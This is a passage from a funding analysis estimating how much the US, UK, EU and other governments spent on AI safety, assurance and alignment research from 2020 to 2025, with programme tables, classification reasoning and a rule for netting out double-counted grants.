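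Actual spending for 2018 appears in the budget book for fiscal 2020, so finding actual spending for 2020 to 2025 requires the six books for fiscal 2022 to 2027. It also requires following each programme by name, because DARPA moves programmes between budget lines. According to *Information & Communications Technology*, a summary by the federal contract tracker HigherGov, many of the efforts in this program element moved to new ones in fiscal 2026. Another HigherGov page, *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics*, shows where some of them went. DARPA's work on AI robustness and assured reasoning is now in a program element where few people would look for AI safety. A series that follows the old line would show a fall in 2026 even if the programmes continued unchanged.

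NIST's row in the NITRD tables covers all its AI research, which came to $41.6 million in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $47.1 million in 2025. The most relevant part is the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2023 and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. The Biden administration requested roughly $48 million for it for 2025, but Congress passed a stopgap that mostly kept agencies at existing levels. NIST's total for AI research rose by only $5.5 million, which is consistent with the institute not receiving most of the requested increase. Using the request as an estimate would overstate the institute's funding several times over.

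**IARPA**, the research agency for the intelligence services, takes part in NITRD but has no row in NITRD's budget tables, and it doesn't publish its programme budgets. Some of its contracts are public, but adding them up doesn't give a programme total.

### The programmes

As in the philanthropic series, R marks published figures, D marks calculated figures, and G marks guesses. Amounts are in millions of dollars and cover 2020 to 2025.

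| Programme | Funder | Years | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2017–2021 | 26 G | Overlap |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2018–2022 | 42 G | Half assurance, half overlap |
| GARD | DARPA | 2020–2024 | 65 G | Assurance |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning | DARPA | From 2023 | 39 G | Assurance |
| In the Moment | DARPA | From 2023 | 39 G | Overlap |
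| AI Quantified | DARPA | From 2025 | 7 G | Assurance |
| SABER | DARPA | From 2025 | 7 G | Assurance |
| ASIMOV | DARPA | From 2025 | 7 G | Overlap |
| TrojAI | IARPA | From 2020 | Not public | Overlap |
| Fairness in AI | NSF | 2020–2022 | 10 R | Assurance |
| TRAILS | NSF and NIST | From 2023 | 20 R | Assurance |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | 2023 awards | 6 D | Assurance |
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | NIST | From 2024 | 20 G | Overlap |
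| Total | | | 288 | |

The DARPA guesses are based on the cost of similar programmes. In the 2019 budget book, 13 of the programmes in computer architecture and cyber security had funding in at least two of the three years. They averaged $16 million a year, and single years ranged from $2 million to $35 million. Four programmes that began in 2019 averaged $7 million in their first year and $15 million in their second.

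The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, its last year, and nothing for 2025 because the programme was ending (figures from the justification books, reported in DefenseScoop, 2024). The table is therefore based on assumed spending of $7 million in a programme's first year, $16 million in each middle year and $10 million in the last. GARD's total is 7 + 16 + 16 + 16 + 10 = $65 million.

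The DARPA rows add up to $232 million. A range of 50% either side, or $116 million to $348 million, seems wide enough. The programmes in the sample were mostly about cyber security, AI programmes may cost more or less, and the start dates are approximate. SABER may have spent very little in 2025, since GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award of $4.7 million dated February 2026. Anyone with the six books could replace all these guesses with actual figures in a few days, and they are the figures in the table most worth replacing.

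If TrojAI cost as much as GARD, it would add about $65 million to the overlap category. Mentioning that possibility is safer than including the amount in the total.

### Why the programmes are coded this way

GARD is the clearest case of assurance because it uses robustness techniques to address the danger that a system with the right goal makes a mistake. DARPA announced it in 2019 with the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences worked against specific attacks known in advance, and DARPA wanted defences against a broad range of attacks.

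SABER also funds assurance research. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI under conditions where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025). SABER tests whether military systems hold up outside the laboratory, when the attacker can do neither.

Explainable AI developed models whose decisions people could understand. This is interpretability research, so it counts as overlap. TrojAI looks for hidden triggers that attackers have planted in models. It counts as overlap because the attacker's role suggests assurance, while someone worried about a deceptive system would also inspect a model for hidden behaviour. ASIMOV aims to build a benchmark for the ethics of autonomous weapons and other military systems. DARPA wanted measures that outsiders could check, because the debate about machine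 ethics had been mostly qualitative. ASIMOV counts as overlap because this report puts all evaluations, including benchmarks, in that category.

Assured Autonomy is split half and half, as is SRI's project under it. The programme on neuro-symbolic reasoning (which combines neural networks with explicit logic) and the one on quantifying AI count as assurance because both aim for guarantees about what a system can do.

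The two NSF programmes on trustworthy AI are harder to classify. NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for Fairness in AI, and the table includes only NSF's share. In 2023, NSF announced $20 million over five years for the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), with NIST as a partner. TRAILS is a university consortium led by the University of Maryland, and its research includes how to involve the public in designing AI.

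Both count as assurance because of the "trustworthy" label, but neither has much to do with verification or robustness against attack. A reader who wants only technical assurance can remove $30 million. NITRD reports NIST giving $4.7 million to the national AI institutes in fiscal 2023 and $1.3 million in 2024. Some or all of this is probably for TRAILS and already in the $20 million, so adding it could count the same money twice.

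The AI Safety Institute mostly tests models with its own staff, so its spending on evaluations is mostly in-house. The $20 million in the table is the sum of the $10 million ceilings for 2024 and 2025.

### Did any programme target misalignment?

No federal programme in these years seems to have had misalignment as its main target, but several came close to it.

NSF's call for safe learning-enabled systems, whose 2023 awards came to about $6 million in public money, listed misalignment as one of several kinds of failure. DARPA's In the Moment programme used the word "alignment" in its work on difficult decisions where experts disagree, such as which casualties to treat first. Researchers measured how closely an algorithm's choices matched those of people whom others would trust to decide. This technique is a form of alignment because it concerns whose judgement a machine should follow, but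 the programme didn't address the danger of systems that pursue aims of their own, so it goes in the overlap category.

NIST's institute was the most likely place in government for work on misalignment, because its researchers tested the most advanced models. But its published evaluations with the UK institute concentrated on whether models could help with biological research or cyberattacks and whether their safeguards worked, which are mainly questions about misuse.

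NITRD's classification guidance also comes close to naming the alignment problem. It gives security challenges unique to AI, such as the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals", as an example of core AI research. This treats a flawed goal as a weakness that an attacker might use, whereas an alignment researcher would worry about it even with no attacker.

The programme list shows zero spending on alignment, but it can miss grants to individual professors. NSF funds many projects on how machines learn what people want, and these grants have no programme name that identifies them as alignment research. The only way to find them is to search the awards themselves.

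### Keyword searches and programme lists

Searching NSF's awards for words such as "safety", "robust" and "alignment" returns far too many unrelated awards. "Alignment" can also mean lining up two DNA sequences in genetics, or how well a test matches a curriculum in education research. "Safety" also returns awards on road and laboratory safety. NSF requires applicants to explain the wider benefits of their work, so an abstract on computer chips may mention trustworthy AI in its last sentence even if none of the money funds it.

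DARPA's 2019 book allows a small test of the same problem. Searching the cyber security project for "safe", "reliable" and "robust" finds at least three programmes, for which DARPA requested $66.7 million in fiscal 2020:

- $22.5 million for software agents that can find and disable networks of hijacked computers. DARPA wanted these agents to be "safe and reliable".
- $22.0 million for restarting the power grid after a cyberattack, because one of the plans mentions a "robust capability" for detecting anomalies.
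- $22.2 million for using memory more efficiently in large computing systems, which should deliver services "reliably".

Together they are 26% of the project's request. Only the first has any connection with AI safety, because its agents act on their own and have to limit their side effects, but its purpose is to fight malware. Searching for "AI" wouldn't narrow the list much either. DARPA officials told DefenseScoop that about 70% of the agency's programmes involve AI, machine learning or autonomy, while the AI area accounts for only a quarter of the money DARPA reports to NITRD.

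A list of safety programmes misses relevant projects funded elsewhere. Most NSF grants come from general programmes such as "Robust Intelligence", which covers much of AI, and from awards to early-career researchers.

Both methods can be checked against a hand count for fiscal 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' keyword search found about 1,000 AI awards for that year. From hand-sorted samples, its analysts estimated that 10% to 15% of annual AI funding went to trustworthy AI, in which they included interpretability, robustness, privacy and fairness. That is 100 to 150 awards if the relevant grants were of average size. The keyword search therefore found seven to ten times as many awards as the hand count. Of the named NSF programmes in the table, only Fairness in AI made awards that year, about a dozen, so the programme list probably found about a tenth of the relevant awards. The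 keyword search was for AI in general. Adding safety terms would bring it closer to the hand count, but it is unclear by how much.

For fiscal 2024, the same estimate gives $55 million to $83 million, which is 10% to 15% of the $550 million NSF reported in the AI area. The named programmes account for only a small part of this. TRAILS contributes $4 million when spread over its five years, and the awards for safe learning-enabled systems contribute a few million more. At the 2024 level, six years of NSF funding for trustworthy AI would total $330 million to $495 million. This is probably somewhat high, because NSF's AI budget was likely smaller in 2020. It also assumes that the share in NSF's computing directorate, where the analysts took their sample, applies to the other directorates.

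Replacing the three NSF rows with the middle of that range, $412 million, gives a federal total of $664 million. Using the low and high figures for DARPA and NSF gives a range of about $470 million to $860 million. Adding the NSF estimate to the named programmes would count their awards twice, because the estimate is based on a sample that already includes them.

If 12 of 100 sampled awards from one year are relevant, the true share for that year could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18%. Pooling 500 awards from five years narrows the range to between 9% and 15%, which is precise enough to estimate assurance spending but not alignment spending, because alignment awards are much rarer. If 1% of NSF's AI grants were for alignment, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 500 would be expected to contain five, and if one coder reclassified two borderline abstracts,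 the estimate would change by 40%.

As an illustration rather than an estimate, one per cent of the 2024 figure would be $5.5 million a year, or $33 million over six years, which is about a fifth of what philanthropy spent on alignment alone over the period. Finding out whether the real number is nearer $5 million or $100 million would require screening all the awards with a language model and reading the few hundred it flags.

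### AI Forge and the 2026 budget

AI Forge is the clearest sign of a change in what the government pays for. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told DARPA to start a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack. The agencies' notices, DARPA's *AI Forge* and NSF's *AI Forge*, describe the result as a joint programme developed in close collaboration with CAISI. A forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose and fund research led by universities, and a non-profit will run it.

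The definition of AI control, reproduced in University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, matters most for classifying the spending. It requires control tools to give strong evidence that a model behaves reliably and within bounds today, and to lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The first aim belongs to assurance and the second to alignment, though no programme in the table states the second. Control therefore goes in the overlap category with interpretability, while robustness goes under assurance.

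Funding for AI Forge is still small and uncertain, and none of it belongs in the 2020 to 2025 total. Neither agency's notice gives a total budget. *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a summary of the June request for information by the contracting company Govly, lists $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. *AI Forge Research Forum*, by GovSignals, the company that hosts the forum's website, mentions 15 challenges for universities to work on. Funding one project per challenge would cost between $11 million and $45 million in total. The first round of applications has closed, but GovSignals' *About AI Forge* still showed no active projects when 129 institutions had joined.

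Some of the money may be private. DARPA settled the challenges at a workshop with eight leading AI companies and hopes the programme will make it easier for such companies to invest in these areas themselves (DARPA, 2026). If they pay into the forum, their share should go in the industry column.

AI Forge also comes as the White House wants to cut AI research spending overall, to $2.8 billion in fiscal 2026, a third less than the estimate for 2025. NSF's core AI budget would fall from $549 million to $412 million and DARPA's from $324 million to $242 million. NITRD warns that final spending may differ from these requests. If Congress agreed to them and the share for trustworthy AI stayed the same, NSF's ordinary grants in that field would lose $14 million to $21 million a year. AI Forge would add less than that if it funded 15 projects at the lowest price.

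## Spending by the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments, 2020 to 2025

Governments outside the United States put about $450 million into named safety programmes between 2020 and 2025, compared with about $290 million for the named US programmes. Britain accounts for roughly three-quarters of the $450 million. The largest item is its AI Security Institute, which does most of its research in-house. The institute spent about $19 million on alignment research in the central estimate.

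The amounts below are in millions of dollars, again marked as published (R), calculated (D) or guessed (G).

| Programme | Government | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | UK | 192 G | Overlap, about a tenth alignment |
| Safeguarded AI | UK | 42 G | Overlap |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | UK | 42 R | Assurance |
| Responsible AI UK | UK | 38 R | Assurance |
| BRAID | UK | 20 R | Assurance |
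| Networks on trustworthy and safe AI | EU | 33 G | Assurance |
| Robustness projects from one 2021 call | EU | 42 G | Assurance |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canada | 8 D | Overlap |
| Digital Trust Centre | Singapore | 18 G | Assurance |
| Trustworthy AI research plan | South Korea | 18 D | Assurance |
| Total | | 453 | |

The figures for the institute and Safeguarded AI start from official budgets and accounts. The rest come from announcements, and those for the EU and Asia are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Australia's institute opened after 2025, and the table has no amounts for Japan or China.

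### Exchange rates and multi-year promises

The conversions use rounded average rates for the year in which a government made the commitment:

| Dollars per | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pound | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Euro | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.13 |

A programme of £100 million is worth $138 million at the 2021 rate and $124 million at the 2022 rate, so spending in dollars can appear to fall by 10% even if spending in pounds stays the same. Converting every year at today's rate would avoid this, but the dollar figures for past years would change with every update.

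For institutes with a yearly budget, the table gives each year's amount. For research programmes with a fixed sum, it counts the full sum in the year of approval, as in the philanthropic series. Counting the full sum matters most for Responsible AI UK and BRAID, because both run past 2025.

### The AI Security Institute's budget

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Foundation models are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the first pilots in public services were due within six months. Someone classifying the announcement by its main purpose would have counted none of the £100 million as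 safety research.

The purpose of the £100 million soon changed. When the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce, it said the same money would back "vital AI safety research" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the institute and published its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). A list that includes both the taskforce and the institute would count the £100 million twice.

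In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and called this "continued investment". That October, DSIT (2025) published plans to give it £60 million in each of the following four years, or £240 million in total. According to a footnote, the money is meant to maintain current operations. The annual amount is 9% lower in cash terms than in 2025–26, while the department's whole research budget is due to grow faster than inflation over the period.

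No comparable line covers the first two years. If the initial £100 million was split equally between 2023–24 and 2024–25, the formula for converting British financial years gives £37.5 million for calendar 2023, £50 million for 2024 and £62 million for 2025, a total of about £150 million, or $192 million. A different split would change the amounts for each calendar year but not the total in pounds.

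The estimate is more likely too high than too low. Some of the early money may have gone to the infrastructure and procurement that ministers first had in mind, or may not have been spent at all. If only half of it reached the institute's research, the six-year total falls to about £100 million, or $129 million. DSIT warns that its planned figures may not match year-end spending, since it can move money between years and away from programmes that underspend. The research agency ARIA spent £152 million of the £184 million that the same plans allocated to it for 2025–26.

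However, the institute's budget understates the cost of its work because it excludes the cost of using national AI supercomputers. The government has paid for those machines through a separate programme, the AI Research Resource, which is part of the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify how many years this covers. If it is spread over the three years from 2027–28, the institute's budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it covers only one year, that year's budget triples. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the sum to $161 million. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same Budget contains £40 million for a National Agentic Security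 Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, which is closer to policing than to research. None of this money belongs in the totals for 2020 to 2025.

### How much of it is alignment research

Most of the institute's budget pays for its own staff and the computing they use. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. If each earns £100,000 and, as a rule of thumb, a researcher costs twice their salary, 100 people cost about £20 million a year. The other £46 million of the 2025–26 budget has to cover computing, contractors, grants and non-technical staff.

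Most of the risks the staff work on have little to do with a system pursuing the wrong goal. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, and its published tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the strength of models' safeguards, and autonomous systems. A ministerial answer from October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), gives a similar list with criminal misuse in place of safeguards.

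The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the new name better reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The institute's money therefore doesn't pay for the fairness research that is often classed as "trustworthy AI".

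But the institute does more than test models. In a comparison with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, a minister said the AI Security Institute's work includes developing ways to reduce AI risks as well as studying them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Some of that work was alignment research, done by the team whose members later left to found Resolution.

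The published documents above don't divide the budget by team, so the alignment share has to be a range:

| Case | Assumption | £ million | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A tenth of the budget, in 2025 only | 6 | 8 |
| Central | A tenth of the budget, 2023 to 2025 | 15 | 19 |
| High | A quarter of the budget, 2023 to 2025 | 37 | 48 |

The figure of one tenth is a guess at the share of technical employees who worked on alignment. The low case assumes that hardly anyone did in the first two years, when the institute was hiring and preparing its first tests. The figure of one quarter assumes that the minister's four risk areas received equal money and that all work on autonomous systems counted as alignment. That is too generous, because much of the work on autonomous systems consists of evaluations, which belong in the overlap category. It is still a reasonable upper limit, since some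 research on safeguards or monitoring could also be about deceptive models.

A reader who classifies spending by type of danger might exclude the institute's tests for weapons and cyberattacks from the overlap category, since they concern people misusing a model that follows instructions. Under the equal-weights assumption, this would remove up to three-quarters of the institute's budget from the category, along with much of the funding for the US institute, whose published tests concentrated on the same risks.

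The central share is a poor guide to 2026 because the Resolution team left that year. The institute's grants also became more important in 2026, when the Alignment Project announced its first awards. These figures exclude the Alignment Project, which has several backers.

### The institute's smaller grants

The institute's two earlier grant programmes are small but easy to misdate and count twice. The government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety" at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Five months later, UK AISI opened applications for grants of up to £200,000. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the first phase had £4 million for around 20 projects, with the rest of the £8.5 million to follow. Adding up the summit announcement, the call and the awards would give £16.5 million for a programme that had given out about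 £4 million.

The awards also have two reported dates. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported them in March 2026 on the blog of a company that sells a grant-finding service. But a September 2025 update to *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024) dates them to February 2025. The update predates the blog post, so the awards can't have been new in 2026. Using the blog's date would exclude the whole £4 million from the period.

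Little of this money went to alignment or assurance. The programme studies what happens when hospitals, energy grids and financial markets all rely on AI, and its projects include research on deepfakes in elections and on how organisations manage risk. Perhaps half could count as assurance, because research on protecting critical infrastructure examines whether AI systems will work dependably there.

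Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund offering grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. The fund's topics include preventing misuse, protecting critical systems from failure, alignment and human oversight. If these four topics received equal shares, about half the money, or £2.5 million, would go to alignment research, counting human oversight as part of it.

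Both programmes are probably funded from the institute's budget line, so the table doesn't add their spending to the institute's. Two bodies within UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, were partners in the systemic safety grants, so a search of UKRI's records might find the same awards again.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky research and gives its programme directors unusual freedom to change course. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme concerns mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Under the original plan, mathematicians and software engineers would build tools for describing a system's surroundings and proving what the system would do in them. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop machine learning that could use those tools. Other teams would then apply the resulting "gatekeeper"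 AI to tasks such as balancing an energy grid.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply much of what the non-profit was meant to build. He told colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

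ARIA also changed the applications. It had hoped to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a restricted service with safety guarantees rather than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan depended on the most dangerous systems not becoming openly available, and ARIA concedes in *Safeguarded AI* that rapid progress has falsified that hypothesis. ARIA dropped a planned second round of grants for physical systems and moved the work to cybersecurity. In the latest version of *Safeguarded AI*, it invites teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software.

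The pivot affects how to classify the money. Until late 2025 the programme belonged in the overlap category, because it used formal proof to guard against very capable AI. The cybersecurity grants use formal proof to stop attackers from exploiting faulty software. They count as assurance at most, because in many of them AI writes the proof and is not the system being examined. ARIA still describes the programme as "backed by £59m", so anyone who classified the headline figure in 2024 and did not recheck it would miss the change.

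ARIA spent £2.3 million in 2024–25 and £14.6 million in 2025–26 on Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that included the programme, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). Converted to calendar years, that is about £13 million by the end of 2025, or 22% of the announced budget.

Commitments were higher than payments, but ARIA's accounts don't give them by programme, so this estimate uses figures for the whole agency. ARIA had £295 million of active agreements in March 2025 and spent £128.5 million on research over the following year, or 44% of that amount. If Safeguarded AI spent at the same rate, its £14.6 million of spending implies contracts worth about £33 million. The table uses £33 million, with a range from £13 million, the amount already paid, to £41 million, the full budget minus the cancelled award.

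ARIA has moved the programme from Mathematics for Safe AI to another research area, Trust Everything, Everywhere, which also includes a programme on how AI agents can deal securely with one another. If the next accounts follow this change, reported spending on Mathematics for Safe AI will fall sharply and reported spending on Trust Everything, Everywhere will jump from £0.3 million, even if the programme's own spending does not change.

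### The research councils

Britain funded assurance research well before it set up the AI Safety Institute. In 2020 UKRI began its £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which ran a central hub and seven research groups. Four groups covered technical subjects (resilience, security, functionality and verifiability), and the other three covered trust, responsibility, and governance and regulation, which are mostly law, ethics and social science. If the money was split equally among the seven subjects, about £19 million went to assurance in the strict, technical sense.

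Responsible AI UK, also led from the University of Southampton, followed in 2023 with £31 million. It funds work ranging from tools for auditing AI systems to research on their use in health care and policing. BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) has £15.9 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council to bring philosophers, artists and historians into decisions about AI. BRAID funds research on responsible AI, but not on whether a system performs dependably.

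The table counts all three programmes as assurance, as it did the American programmes with "trustworthy" in their titles. A stricter count would include only £19 million of the first, perhaps half of the second and none of BRAID, which would lower the British assurance total from $100 million to about $44 million.

Neither count includes ordinary grants. In October 2024 a minister told Parliament that UKRI had allocated more than £1 billion to AI research, including doctoral training, the Turing Institute, Responsible AI UK and BRAID (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). If UKRI's share for trustworthy AI matched the 10% to 15% estimated for NSF, it would be £100 million to £150 million, compared with £80 million for the three named programmes. The comparison is loose because UKRI's total also includes a scheme that helps businesses adopt AI, but it suggests that named programmes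 cover more of the field in Britain than in the United States.

The institute's £66 million budget for 2025–26 is large by British standards, at about a quarter of the government's average yearly spending on AI in the decade to 2023. The government spent more than £2.5 billion over that decade, or about £250 million a year, according to PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023).

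### Finding projects in Horizon Europe

The EU pays for most of its research through seven-year programmes, Horizon 2020 until 2020 and Horizon Europe since 2021. The European Commission lists the projects in a public database called CORDIS. Each entry has a title, a summary of objectives, the dates, the partners, the code of the call that the project answered, and the EU's contribution. The whole database can be downloaded as spreadsheets, which is better than using the search box because an analyst can repeat every step:

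1. Download the project files for both programmes, because grants signed in 2020 and some signed in 2021 belong to Horizon 2020.
2. Keep projects signed between 2020 and 2025.
3. Read the Commission's work programmes and note the codes of calls on trustworthy, robust or explainable AI. Select every project with one of those codes.
4. Search the remaining summaries for terms such as "verification", "human oversight" and "alignment", and read the matches.
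5. Record the EU's maximum contribution, not the total cost, which can include money from companies.
6. Sort the projects with the same categories as the American and British awards.

This method relies mainly on the call codes in step 3 because keywords are especially unreliable here. The Commission promotes trustworthy AI as a general policy and asks applicants to show that any AI they use is technically robust, so a crop-monitoring project may promise trustworthy AI in its summary. Searching for "loss of control" can also return unrelated projects, because the phrase is a standard aviation term for a common cause of crashes and describes binge eating in medicine.

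The best-known projects are networks of laboratories. In 2020 the Commission gave roughly €50 million to four networks of AI research centres and a body to coordinate them. Only TAILOR, which received about €12 million, had trustworthy AI as its main subject. The other three worked on machine learning in general, AI that collaborates with people, and AI for the media. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, started in 2022 with about €7 million and studies robustness, privacy and human oversight. ENFIELD, a network for trustworthy and energy-efficient AI, followed in 2023 with around €11 million. TAILOR, ELSA and ENFIELD together received about $33 million.

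Single projects received more than the networks. The table's $42 million for a 2021 call on "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency" in AI is a guess based on an assumed ten projects at €4 million each. One of them, SAFEXPLAIN, works on deep learning for cars, trains and spacecraft, where engineers have to prove to a regulator that a system is safe. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program had a similar aim. The exact sum could be found in an afternoon by downloading the project file.

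The EU's clearest spending on loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes human oversight, is a 2025 tender from the Commission's AI Office. The office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The tender is for technical help worth €9.08 million and has six parts. One part covers loss of control, and the others include weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An equal split would give loss of control about €1.5 million. The tender is for services, not research grants, so it appears in the EU's procurement records and not in CORDIS. The work is mostly risk modelling and evaluations, so it belongs in the overlap category, in the year when the Commission signs each contract.

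The EU total of $75 million is probably far too low. The Commission aims to invest €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, a programme that helps organisations adopt new technology. If 10% to 15% of that went to trustworthy AI, the total over five years would be €500 million to €750 million. That estimate is too high because much of the money pays for adoption, but the named projects add up to only about €70 million. The list of named NSF programmes was also incomplete.

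From 2021 to 2023 Britain was outside Horizon Europe, and its government paid British partners directly under a guarantee, so CORDIS understates what governments spent on projects with British members. Since 2024 Britain has paid into the programme, so an estimate that counts Horizon projects in full should leave out the British contribution to avoid counting it twice. DSIT's plans allocate £2.7 billion to EU programmes for 2025–26, but that also covers the Copernicus satellites and the remaining guarantee payments.

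CORDIS also omits national programmes within the EU. France's Confiance.ai had a budget of about €45 million over four years from 2021 to help companies such as Airbus and Thales certify AI in critical products. The state and the companies shared the cost. If the state paid half, its share would add about $27 million of assurance research, more than any single EU network received.

### Other governments

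**Canada** set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute in its 2024 budget and opened the institute that November. Spread evenly, this is C$10 million a year, or about C$12 million ($8 million) up to December 2025. The institute supports both government testing and outside research, so its spending stays in the overlap category until its projects are sorted. The institute is also a partner in the Alignment Project, so its spending may also be counted in that programme's total.

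**Australia** announced A$29.9 million for its own AI safety institute in late 2025, to open in early 2026. None of this was spent by the end of 2025. The national science agency, CSIRO, already had researchers working on responsible AI, whose salaries are part of its general budget.

**Singapore** put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made the centre its AI safety institute two years later. The table includes half of that money ($18 million) because the centre also develops ways to share data without exposing it. The safety institute has no separate line because that could count the centre twice.

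**Japan** opened an AI safety institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, so the institute's spending should appear in that agency's accounts. Separately, the Japan Science and Technology Agency has given research grants since 2020 to teams working on "trusted quality AI systems", which is assurance research in title and content. Every ten teams at ¥300 million each would add about $28 million at the 2020 rate of ¥107 to the dollar.

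**South Korea** planned to spend about ₩30 billion from 2022 to 2026 on research into explainable, fair and robust AI. A proportional share for 2022 to 2025 is ₩24 billion, or $18 million at ₩1,330 to the dollar, though actual spending may have differed. The country's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state electronics laboratory, so ETRI's accounts would include the institute's costs.

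**China** is probably the largest omission from the table. Its AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, connects existing universities and laboratories, so most of the research money has to be traced through them and through the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds university research. Grant titles are harder to search in Chinese than in English because *anquan* means both safety and security. A search for it returns work on protecting networks and data as well as work on the behaviour of AI models, and a translated title may use either English word.

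## Counting jointly funded programmes once

Adding the philanthropic and government totals would count some money twice, because funders pay into one another's programmes and keep separate records. Most of these overlaps are small. They matter most when they involve both public and philanthropic money, because they then distort each sector's share as well as the total.

### How a dollar gets counted twice

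Two partners may each report the full value of a programme they share. In September 2026 LawZero announced C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported it as a single sum. If one analyst enters C$300 million for Canada and another enters the same sum for Germany, a combined list will total C$600 million. Without a published split, the safest entry is one line of C$300 million under "joint, public".

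One funder's grant may also pass through another. If a foundation gives money to a smaller fund, the fund gives it to a researcher, and both publish their grants, then adding the two lists counts the same money twice, even though each list is correct.

Finally, someone may add a programme's funding to an agency budget that already includes it. A safety institute's grant scheme has its own name, press release and total, so it looks like extra money even when the institute pays for it from its annual budget.

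### The netting rule

One rule removes the duplicates:

Net total = all grants made by the funders in the set − grants from one funder in the set to another

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to researchers and $4 million to a regranting fund. The fund raises another $6 million from individual donors, grants $9 million to researchers and keeps $1 million for salaries. The recorded grants add up to 10 + 4 + 9 = $23 million. Subtracting the $4 million transfer leaves $19 million, which is what the researchers received.

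The next step is to credit each dollar to its original source. The foundation supplied 40% of the fund's income, so it gets credit for 40% of the fund's grants, or $3.6 million:

| | Grants as recorded | After netting | Credited to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 14 | 10 | 13.6 |
| Regranting fund | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Individual donors | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Total | 23 | 19 | 19 |

Splitting the fund's grants in proportion to its income is a convention. If the foundation gave its $4 million for a particular purpose, the grants for that purpose should be credited to the foundation instead.

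An analyst should subtract a transfer only if the sum includes both the original gift and the later grants. If the foundation's gift to the fund is filed under a programme that the analyst left out, the $4 million was never in the total, and subtracting it would make the total too low.

The gift and the spending may also fall in different years. For example, the foundation might record its gift in December 2022 and the fund might spend it in 2023. Netting counts the money in 2023, when it reaches a researcher. This hardly affects a six-year total, but it can move money between years in an annual series.

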